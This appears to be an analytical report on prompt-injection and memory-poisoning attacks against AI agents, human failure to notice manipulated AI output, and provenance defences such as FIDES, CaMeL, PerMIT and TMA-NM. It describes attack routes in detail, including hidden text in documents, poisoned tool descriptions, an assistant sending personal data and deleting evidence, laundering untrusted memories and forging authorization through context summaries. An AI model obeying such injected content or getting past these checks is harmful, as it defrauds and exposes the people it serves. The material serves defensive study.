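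In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that an attacker has manipulated the assistant they are using. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with a working mailbox, documents and code, and recruited 303 people online. Most used AI tools frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack.

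| What the attack corrupted | Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | Hidden text in the job advert put an odd spelling in the letter |
| Perception | Choose the best candidate | Hidden text in a CV inflated one person's qualifications |
| Perception | Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire raised the patient's risk score |
| Perception | Assess an applicant's code | A comment in the code misled the assessment |
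| Perception | Answer a question from the web | A web page made the assistant invent citations |
| Memory | Get advice on adding a software package | A false guide led to a malicious package |
| Memory | Book an appointment, then a flight | Health details from the first booking appeared in the second |
| Memory | Review and answer emails | The assistant sent out personal data and deleted the evidence |
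| Action | Compare transport options | A tool's description made the assistant add $10 to a rival's fare |

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The attacks had worked in 98.9% of trial runs with that model, so nearly everyone received manipulated output. The medical report comes closest to a false record, because another doctor might later rely on its inflated score.

Li and colleagues measured whether participants perceived the attack and whether they identified it accurately. Participants counted as perceiving it if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". To count as identifying it, they also had to describe correctly how the attack worked. Someone who found a spelling odd but took it for a typing error would meet only the first standard. Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start,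 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it accurately.

The paper presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, but its figures for each group fit a share of tasks (47 of 549). The 2.7% also fits a share of tasks (15 of 549). Since everyone did three tasks, the share of people who noticed something at least once was higher. Across the whole study, including the groups with stronger warnings, it was 85 of 303, or 28%. The other 218 people went through three attacks without reporting anything odd.

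The perception measure can overstate how many participants noticed an attack, because it counts "unsure" answers and the paper describes no comparison group with an honest assistant. Some participants might have given the same answers about normal output. The measure can also understate how careful participants were, because some attacks left little to notice. For example, a person comparing fares had no easy way to know that the assistant had added $10 to one of them.

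The measure also covers only what people noticed, not what they would have done next. The participants were paid volunteers in a simulation, with no patient or employer to answer to. A real clerk might take more care, or less when busy. The sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation just after asking whether the participant noticed it. If people filled one in after every task, they had reason to be suspicious during later tasks. That would probably have raised the detection rates, so it can't explain why they were so low.

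### Confidence and expertise

Before starting, 97% of participants said they trusted AI at least moderately to complete tasks accurately. About three quarters said they often checked its output, and a similar share felt confident they could spot problems. But the more confident participants noticed something at about the same rate as the less confident (8.0% of tasks versus 8.9%).

Trust during the task looked more important. People who reported low trust in the assistant's output noticed something in 23% of tasks, compared with 7% for everyone else. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that habitual scepticism protects people. But participants rated their trust after finishing the task, and anyone who had spotted a problem would report less trust as a result. Measuring trust beforehand avoids this problem, but those results were mixed. People who noticed an attack had started with slightly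 lower trust on average (3.68 out of 5, against 3.96), yet another analysis in the same paper found no difference in detection between people with high and low initial trust.

Surprisingly, experts in the study noticed problems less often than other participants. With only the disclaimer, people with advanced IT or coding experience noticed something wrong in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for the others. None of the experts noticed the malicious package, while 8.1% of the others did. When the assistant assessed an applicant's code, the rates were 9.1% for experts and 13.5% for the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of the assistant's output but take the process behind it for granted. For example, a developer may see that a suggested package would solve the problem and so never check who published it.

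The explanation is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The overall difference is 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342, which could easily be chance, and the two coding results come from even fewer people. The data fit the modest conclusion that technical expertise gave little protection. The difference by education is statistically stronger. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, though a higher degree is not the same as expertise in the task.

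The coding tasks are also a limited guide to code review, because participants judged an assistant's assessment or recommendation and were not asked to find a bug planted in code the assistant had written.

### Six ways of missing an attack

From the participants' comments and behaviour, Li and colleagues describe six patterns of thinking that led people to miss attacks:

- **Task-focused tunnelling:** concentrating so hard on finishing the task that nothing else gets attention.
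- **Partial verification:** checking the first few results and trusting the rest.
- **Utility override:** accepting a known risk because the assistant saves so much work.
- **Transparency preference:** taking a security warning as a sign of a well-made system.
- **Algorithmic adherence:** assuming that an assistant that performs well must also be safe.
- **Vigilance degradation:** checking less after a run of good experiences.

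The researchers argue that these patterns reinforce one another, so that people check a useful assistant less, and checking less leads them to trust it more. They support this mainly with quotations. A session of about 40 minutes is too short to show trust building over months, and the researchers call for longer studies inside organisations.

Checking only some entries is a particular problem for records because an attacker needs only one false entry. If an assistant has opened two hundred tickets and one is false, a clerk who checks a few will probably find nothing wrong and trust the rest more.

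### Which warnings helped

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. Participants who saw only a disclaimer at the start noticed something wrong in 8.6% of tasks, and only 24% of them confirmed having seen the disclaimer. Those who saw a small reminder beside every response noticed something wrong in 20.0% of tasks. The figure was 25.0% for a third group, whose work was interrupted when the output looked suspicious by an alert that stayed until they acknowledged it.

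People correctly explained the attack in 17.2% of tasks with the alert, compared with 2.7% with the disclaimer, so at least some of them understood the problem and weren't just saying that something was odd because the alert had prompted them to.

How much the alert helped depended on the task.

| Task | Noticed something, disclaimer only | Noticed something, with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
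| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can reread a letter or open a citation in seconds, but confirming a fare or the authenticity of an email takes longer. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so one person's response changes a figure by about five percentage points. The explanation is still consistent with the labelling experiment, in which extra effort led people to correct fewer errors. A claim that a phone call took place is among those that take longest to check.

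Warnings also had an unwanted effect. Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still noticed nothing often trusted AI more afterward. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

The paper reports inconsistent group sizes for the three warnings. It says the researchers randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to them, but its results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the assignment was not fully random, differences between the people in each group may explain part of the difference in results. The alert would also be harder to use outside a laboratory, because a program would first have to recognise the output as suspicious. That would be difficult with the Northfield ticket.

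### Clinicians checking AI drafts

Medicine offers more direct evidence about professionals, because clinicians already review AI drafts of notes and messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians each edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

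On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The study is small, and four errors can't represent everything that might go wrong in a message. But the physicians were checking material in their own field, and the study measured what they did, which HAT-Lab did not.

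People may not find missing information harder to spot than a wrong statement, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors.

AI reviewers, however, had much more trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues gave models the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the note, one with an error, and measured how often a model scored the faulty version lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight reviewer setups, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. An organisation that adds a second model to back up tired staff may therefore get little help with omissions, the second error of automation bias.

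*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Human review may have worked better here than in the message study partly because speech recognition tends to produce words that look wrong in context, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. A clinician reviewing their own note also remembers the consultation. Careful review takes time, though. In simulations covered by the paper, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

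The second finding comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which compared 1,438 drafts that clinicians discarded in practice with 132 that they used. An automated checker found 0.69 errors per discarded draft and 0.27 per used draft, so the clinicians were rejecting many of the bad ones. They seemed best at avoiding obvious faults, such as a wrong name or an incomplete answer. A few subtler faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failure to refer the patient for more urgent care. That difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 messages, so it is at most weak evidence that subtle errors get through.

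The share of errors that reviewers miss also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a medical note from a recorded consultation. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard the auditors applied. Biro and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves, but a company can't do that when it counts the errors already in its records.

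### Reading the summary first

In the medical studies, clinicians could compare the draft with a patient's message or their own memory of a consultation. But people often read a summary before anything else. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested how much this order matters in *First Impressions* (September 2026). They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading whichever of those two they hadn't yet seen.

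The researchers made positive and negative versions of real Amazon summaries by reversing every judgement in them. The summary therefore often contradicted the reviews beside it, much as a manipulated summary contradicts its source.

According to the study's statistical model, the summary moved people's attitudes towards its own verdict by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. A negative summary had the largest effect, moving attitudes by about 1.5 points when people read it first. A positive summary read first moved them by 0.3 points, perhaps because people who already liked a product had little room to like it more.

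The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two sources disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. Original material can therefore correct a false first impression if people read it. The experiment showed everyone the reviews, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary on a search page are less likely to click on the links. The clerk in the Northfield example has only the ticket and would have to look for the email.

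Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating further, and in about 5% they did the opposite. Some of these rankings may have been sensible, since a source can be helpful without changing a rating much. Still, staff may unknowingly give a wrong answer when a manager asks whether they rely on AI summaries.

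The experiment involved camera reviews and dog leashes, with no money at stake, and its summaries were more one-sided than most real ones. It is good evidence that reading order matters, but the effect on a decision about a payment or a diagnosis could be much larger or smaller.

### What a handoff changes

Nearly all of these people knew they were looking at AI output, and most could see some of the material it was based on. Someone who receives a ticket or note may not know that an AI wrote it and may not be able to see any of that material.

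The recipient did not run the session, so they may not recognise false content in the record. In the scribe audit, Fox and colleagues found that two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. The doctor who made the call can recognise this immediately, but a specialist who reads the note a month later has no reason to doubt that somebody examined the patient. Later readers probably catch fewer of these errors, but none of these experiments compared them with the people who ran the session.

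The recipient may also not know that an AI wrote the text, and guessing is unreliable. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which 49 health professionals judged whether GPT or a doctor had written replies to patients. They recognised 73% of the GPT replies but only 50% of the doctors' replies. The test used ten replies of each kind, so they were right about 62% of the time overall, compared with 50% by chance. The test did not measure whether people would believe more false statements if they thought a colleague had written them.

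Staff often already trust the name on a record or the system it appears in. A clerk who sees "confirmed by phone" under a colleague's name has good reason to believe it, because colleagues do make such calls. The clerk may also assume that whoever handled the ticket earlier checked it, while that person assumed the clerk would. Several AI monitors in Hu's tests similarly treated a claim as checked when it came with no evidence. The idea that a colleague's name makes people more likely to believe false AI-written content is an inference from how offices work and from general research on automation bias.

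A handoff could help in some ways. The next reader has not spent an hour watching the assistant do good work, so vigilance degradation may be weaker. A finance clerk may also know things that the assistant's user doesn't, such as who normally makes the calls to Northfield. Whether the loss of context outweighs these advantages probably varies by workplace.

### When people trust AI too little

People sometimes trust machines too little. Studies of simpler algorithms found that people often abandon a tool after seeing it make a minor mistake, and judge it more harshly than a human adviser who makes the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

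Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to errors by a current type of AI tool. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. As a benchmark, the second column of the table gives the most a person should bid if they expect the same success rate and care only about average earnings.

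| Failures seen in ten attempts | Benchmark bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants reasonably bid less after seeing more failures, but they bid well below the benchmark for the most reliable tool and only slightly below it for the least reliable. They seem to have distrusted a good tool too much, although they had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool.

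Clinicians also leave most AI drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the replies that an AI had drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports low adoption in real-world trials. Distrust is only one possible reason. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received an answer. The scoping review found that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and nearly always needed editing.

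Too much distrust also causes problems. A clerk who phones every supplier about every ticket loses most of the time the assistant was meant to save, and may ignore accurate warnings along with false claims. General distrust doesn't offer much protection against a planted record either. People become wary of AI text when they have seen it fail or know they are reading it. A clerk who throws away most AI drafts could still pay the Northfield invoice, because the ticket contains no visible mistake and may not show that an AI wrote it.

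## Tracking the origin of claims inside an agent system

People catch few false claims in AI-written records, partly because the records rarely show where a claim came from. Software can track this for them. If the harness labels everything the assistant writes from the Northfield email with the email's origin, a payment agent can refuse to use the new account number, even if the ticket looks ordinary.

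### Labels, a rule for combining them and a check

Security engineers call this method information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. The software labels each piece of data when it enters the system, works out a label for everything produced from that data, and checks the labels before any action that could do harm.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret. False records are mainly an integrity problem. A request typed by the user is normally trusted, and an email from outside is untrusted. Engineers also call an untrusted label "taint."

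The rule for combining labels is that an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

trust of an output = lowest trust among its inputs

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value from one variable to the next. Nobody can reliably say which words in a language model's context shaped its answer, so the cautious choice is to give the answer the label of the least trusted input the model read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written the data. If Ana and Ben can edit one file, and Ben and Carla can edit another, a summary of both files carries all three names.

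A policy then sets out which actions need trusted inputs. For example, a company might let an agent search its mailbox based on untrusted text, but not make a payment. Ordinary program code checks each action against the policy, so no wording in the untrusted text can create an exception.

### The Northfield claim with labels attached

In the Northfield example, the labels would work as follows.

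| Stage | What goes in | Label on the result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Text from an outside sender | Untrusted | No action yet |
| The assistant opens a ticket | The user's request (trusted) and the email (untrusted) | Untrusted | Passes, because the policy lets tickets contain outside text |
| A later session updates the supplier note | The ticket (untrusted) and the old note (trusted) | Untrusted | Passes for the same reason |
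| A payment agent prepares a transfer | An account number from the note (untrusted) | Untrusted | Stops the payment until someone confirms the account |

The assistant's rewriting removed the sender and the odd sentence, but it doesn't affect the label, because the harness computes the label from what the model read. The ticket system and the note store must save the label and return it with the text. If a later session receives only the text, the harness has to infer a label, and many companies would treat their own ticket system as trusted.

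A label doesn't show whether a claim is true. If Northfield really had changed banks and sent the news by email, the payment would stop at the same point. That is acceptable for bank details, which the company wants to confirm by phone anyway, but stopping to confirm every delivery date would be a nuisance.

### How CaMeL and FIDES keep agents useful

Once an assistant has read one outside email, its whole context is untrusted, and a strict check would block every important action for the rest of the session. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains a common way around this, the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads the untrusted data, while a privileged model that never sees that data plans the work and calls the tools.

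CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this pattern, and its planner writes the plan as code. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as combining isolated planning with user confirmation and policies based on capabilities, which are permissions that travel with each value. Somebody has to write those policies. Without them, according to *Language-Based Agent Control*, CaMeL still separates the two models but does not check where data flows.

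FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, hides data only when it has to. If a tool returns something less trusted than the planner's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planner calls the mail tool, and FIDES puts the text of the emails in a variable.
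2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable, and FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the colleague without ever reading it.

The attacker's text can't change who receives the message, because the planner chooses the recipient without seeing that text, but the text can still change the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email could tell the quarantined model to write an empty one. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside email.

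Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a policy may then let the planner act on the answer. A one-bit answer is too small to carry an injected command, but it can still be false. If the question is whether Northfield's change was confirmed by phone, the forged email produces a false "yes".

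Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, but with checks, no injection that broke the policies succeeded against any agent tested. The table shows the tradeoff in usefulness, measured as the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack under way.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
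| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks on average. The basic agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o handling variables badly. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a fraudulent invoice relies on the same behavior.

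The finding of zero successful attacks is less reassuring for false records. AgentDojo's scoring still counted some attacks as successful with the checks on, and the researchers removed these by hand. They included attacks that changed the text of an answer without affecting the agent's actions or leaking secrets. The researchers also ensured that the labels were correct by marking as untrusted every type of field that an AgentDojo attack used.

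Ordinary developers can now use FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, where labels pass automatically through tool calls. Microsoft announced the release in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026).

### Tracing a claim after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool built to read an agent's logs after it has acted and trace whether outside text influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code.

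NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph, in which each point is a tool call and each link shows that data from one call reached another. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores an origin label with it and restores the label when a later session retrieves the entry. At each sensitive action, it checks what the agent sent for traces of the outside text, first for exact matches, using a unique code added to the source, and then for shared wording and similar meaning.

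An email can also influence an agent's action without any of the email's words appearing in it, for example by making the agent forward a customer's message to a new address. If NeuroTaint finds no matching text, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the email had contained something neutral.

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios covering 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside content was supposed to influence the action. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that reported any path from an outside source to a sensitive action. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of real cases found, and F1 combines the two:

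F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 13 | 16 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 | 92 | 106 |

The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents attacks. FIDES is designed to stop risky actions, so treating every path as dangerous is a reasonable precaution, but in this test it counts as a false alarm whenever the outside text had no effect. The FIDES version also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because of how the researchers connected it. Leaving those four out would raise its F1 only to about 0.58. Cai and colleagues also designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for.

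The test shows that labels can disappear between sessions. In one scenario, an agent saved a financial forecast from an outside document and used it in a report days later. FIDES processed only the second session and had no record of the document. NeuroTaint could connect the report to the document because it had saved its graph, though it also missed some cases in which the agent had reworded the text several times.

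NeuroTaint could help a company trace how it came to pay the wrong account, but only after the payment. A provenance graph also can't show whether a claim was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. The email influenced the Northfield ticket, but nothing supports the statement that someone made a phone call. The survey also found that few systems protect their records against tampering, so an attacker who can edit the log might be able to remove the email from the graph.

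### Three ways to launder an origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) is the most detailed study of labels in long-term memory. Louck argues that many defences rely on something the attacker can change when deciding whether to trust a memory. Some use the memory's wording. Others, called lineage defences, use recorded links from the memory back to its sources.

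Louck describes three ways for untrusted content to get past such defences:

- **The agent's own summary:** The agent rewrites outside text in its own words. In the Northfield case, the email becomes a tidy note, and the link back to the email disappears.
- **A trusted tool that repeats untrusted text:** A later session looks up Northfield in the ticket system. The company trusts that system, so the fraudster's account number now appears to come from a trusted source.
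- **Faked corroboration:** The fraudster sends several emails and puts up a web page, all with the same account number, and the agent takes the repetition as confirmation.

Louck calls a defence malleable if any of these can raise the trust it gives to a memory. The definition orders trust from low to high as untrusted, agent and trusted. Let *D(x)* be the level that defence *D* gives to memory *x*, and let *t(x)* be the same memory after one or more of the three kinds of laundering. The defence is malleable if, for at least one memory and one such *t*,

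*D(t(x)) > D(x)*

A defence is non-malleable if *D(t(x)) ≤ D(x)* in every case. A lineage defence is malleable if it rates the Northfield email as untrusted, loses the link to the email when the agent summarises it in a note, and then rates the note as trusted.

### What the three theorems cover

Louck's theorems concern a small formal model of an agent's memory, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In this model, a system is safe if an untrusted memory can never authorise a consequential action, such as a payment, unless two independent trusted sources back it or the user newly approves that action. A program called a model checker examined every state the model could reach.

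The first theorem is that any defence that relies on wording, or on links inferred from wording, is malleable and can reach an unsafe state. The checker found a short example in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. The second theorem is that the model also reaches an unsafe state if the system does not fix a memory's origin when storing it. The third is that a system is safe if it fixes the origin at that point and raises trust only through the two permitted routes. This held in all 3,270 states.

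The small size of the model matters mainly for the third theorem. The short sequence that broke the malleable defences can also occur in a larger system, but a guarantee for three slots and two sessions might fail with more of them. Louck therefore also argues that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The model checker confirmed this for the small model, but Louck extended it to any number of memories and sessions through reasoning by hand.

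The first theorem is also limited to defences that lose track of the source when the text changes. A system that labels a new note according to everything the model had read does not rely on a link between the text and its source, and Louck would class it with the proposed design.

### The decision rule and its results

Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each memory according to the channel it arrived through. A summary takes the lowest label among its sources, and a tool's output is untrusted if anything the agent passed to the tool was untrusted. Before a consequential action, the system finds the value that matters most, such as the account to pay, and follows these steps:

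1. If no untrusted memory led to that value, allow the action.
2. Otherwise, allow it if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
3. Otherwise, allow it if the user has just approved this exact action.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Two sources count as independent only if they have different owners and don't get data from the same supplier. The company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. The user's approval is valid once, and only for a particular tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't change the account after the user has agreed.

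In the Northfield case, the new account number came from the stored note. The supplier register still has the old number and the bank has confirmed nothing, so the agent would have to ask the user. The words "confirmed by phone" would not count as confirmation, because they arrived in the same untrusted email.

Louck compared this rule with three kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

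| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the memory's wording | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Capabilities, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Wording scores and capabilities did no better against laundered attacks than having no defence. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts through each of the three channels and allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Legitimate actions backed only by an outside source had to wait for the user.

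The zero follows largely from the design, since a fixed rule applied to correct labels blocks whatever it prohibits. The tests of practical use are more informative. On Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. TMA-NM also approved 95 of 96 legitimate actions. In another set of tests, switching off the route through trusted sources reduced the share of useful tasks completed from 96% to 77%, so a rule that refused everything untrusted would have prevented many more useful tasks.

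Making the other defences stricter did not solve the problem. When Louck varied how suspicious a wording-based judge was, the judge stopped every laundered attack only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that approved all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. A lineage defence that refused whenever the origin was unclear stopped attacks that went through summaries but let through 74% of those that used a trusted tool.

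Tracing a value to the memory it came from is difficult in practice. In part of the study, Louck did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. An agent could also piece together an account number from several memories, none of which contained the whole number.

### A dispute over the capability results

The capability defence in Louck's table performed the same as no defence. In October, Jiang and colleagues pointed out that Louck had configured it to treat retrieved memory as trusted. They argue that its failures therefore don't show that every use of CaMeL or FIDES would fail.

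Louck states this assumption and justifies it by saying both systems protect a single session. The FIDES paper partly supports Jiang and colleagues, because its formal model also labels data that a tool writes to storage. But in the NeuroTaint test, FIDES had lost track of the source by the next session. The 68% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a system that discards labels when a session ends, but it doesn't apply to one that saves them.

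Jiang and colleagues' own system, PerMIT, is stricter. It treats only what the user types and the exact values the user confirms as trusted. All tool output starts as untrusted, including results from the company's own systems, and the main model receives only a placeholder for it. When the agent needs the real value, a confirmation screen shows it with its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model decides whether to confirm it.

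The researchers proved two properties, and the proof checker Lean verified them for the single-user version. First, any value that reaches a sensitive tool must come from the user's typing or from a confirmation of that exact value for that tool. Second, untrusted memory can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the confirmation screen shows. Unlike Louck's third theorem, these proofs cover sessions of any length without relying on an argument worked out by hand.

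In effect, the proofs move the whole risk to the confirmation screen, because they assume that whoever approves a value means to. Jiang and colleagues say that "trusted" does not mean factually correct. An approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the purpose, so a clerk who once approved the fraudster's account for the payment tool would not see another warning when the next invoice arrived.

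### When a summary takes the place of the user's request

Some systems decide what an agent may do by reading the user's request before any tool runs. One of them, Progent, would refuse a transfer if the user had asked only about last month's spending. This works only if the user actually wrote the text that is read as the request, and Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compaction can break that assumption.

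They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. Each time, the software put the model's summary into the conversation as a user message. Codex had resisted Dabirsiaghi's forged labels because it kept roles separate while summarising, but its finished summary was still entered as a user message. A system that reads the latest user message to decide what to allow will then read the summary.

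In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account number but gave no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent uses a model to turn the request into a list of permitted actions. The list permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases (59% with a newer model) when the model worked from the summary, and in none when it worked from the user's own words. An agent running under the permissions derived from the summary completed the transfer to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 sessions.

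The strongest summarising models were good at recognising commands but not false information. When an attacker planted an instruction, 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address marked it as suspicious. The models mostly did not mark accounts that were written as plain data.

Fei and colleagues prove that better models can't fully solve this. Suppose a system sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it. Let *p*(real) be the chance that it accepts a value from a genuine document, and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

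*p*(real) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how different genuine and forged documents are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If *d* is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgeries are perfect, it accepts both equally often. This makes precise the more informal argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian about filters that read only an email.

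In their solution, the agent still reads the summary, but the permission system gets only the user's original messages, which the software marks with a cryptographic code when they arrive. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker's action succeeded with this design, compared with seven when the permissions came from the summary. Dabirsiaghi's check instead corrects the summary after a model has written it.

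OpenAI made a similar change to Codex's reviewing model in October, so that it treats summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues tested the reviewer with a rewritten summary that listed a payment to the attacker as the user's pending request. The old version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new version approved none.

The solution protects only what the user has said. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the software can't tell a genuine notice from a forged one, because both arrive through the same mailbox with the same label. It would have to verify the sender, for example through a digital signature. Text that the user pastes into a message also counts as the user's own, as would the prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

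### Wrong labels and compromised sources

All of these systems depend on correct labels at the point of entry. Louck states this as an assumption of the proofs, and Jiang and colleagues make a similar assumption. In practice, someone has to decide which channels to trust. Mail servers can check that a message came from Northfield's domain, but the check would also pass if a criminal broke into Northfield's mailbox and sent the message from there.

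Costa and colleagues mention that a company could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. That would make the agent more useful, but the classifier, like other filters that look for instructions, would probably miss a false claim such as the phone call.

Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controls some of the trusted sources that confirm a value. When two confirmations were required, no attack succeeded with one compromised source, but attacks with two independent compromised sources succeeded in 67% of trials. The success rate was also 67% when the two sources shared a provider, unless the system knew about the connection and counted them as one. Requiring three confirmations stopped attacks with only two compromised sources.

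These results cover compromised sources that confirm an attacker's value, but the decision rule protects less well when a trusted source supplies the false value. If a fraudster changes Northfield's account in the supplier register, no untrusted memory is involved, so the payment passes at step 1 without a second source. PerMIT would still require confirmation unless the user had already approved that account, but the person confirming might well check it against the same register.

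### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

The combining rule only ever lowers trust, so untrusted labels accumulate. Suppose that 10% of a company's documents contain something from outside, and an agent writes each note from several documents chosen at random. The share of notes labelled untrusted would be:

| Documents behind each note | Untrusted notes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
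| 30 | 96% |

Later notes based on these would be even worse. Staff who see a warning on almost every record have little reason to pay attention to it, and an agent that needs approval for almost every action saves them little time.

Engineers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data spread by the same rule. They ran over 9,000 artificial tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, and measured the share of calls that introduced a restricted label or ran under one.

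Direct connections between agents helped, because data didn't pass through other agents on the way. With four sensitive calls per task, sending everything through a central coordinator affected about five percentage points more calls than the ideal layout, though even the ideal layout could not prevent the losses. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But in the best-connected systems, the number of links to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents.

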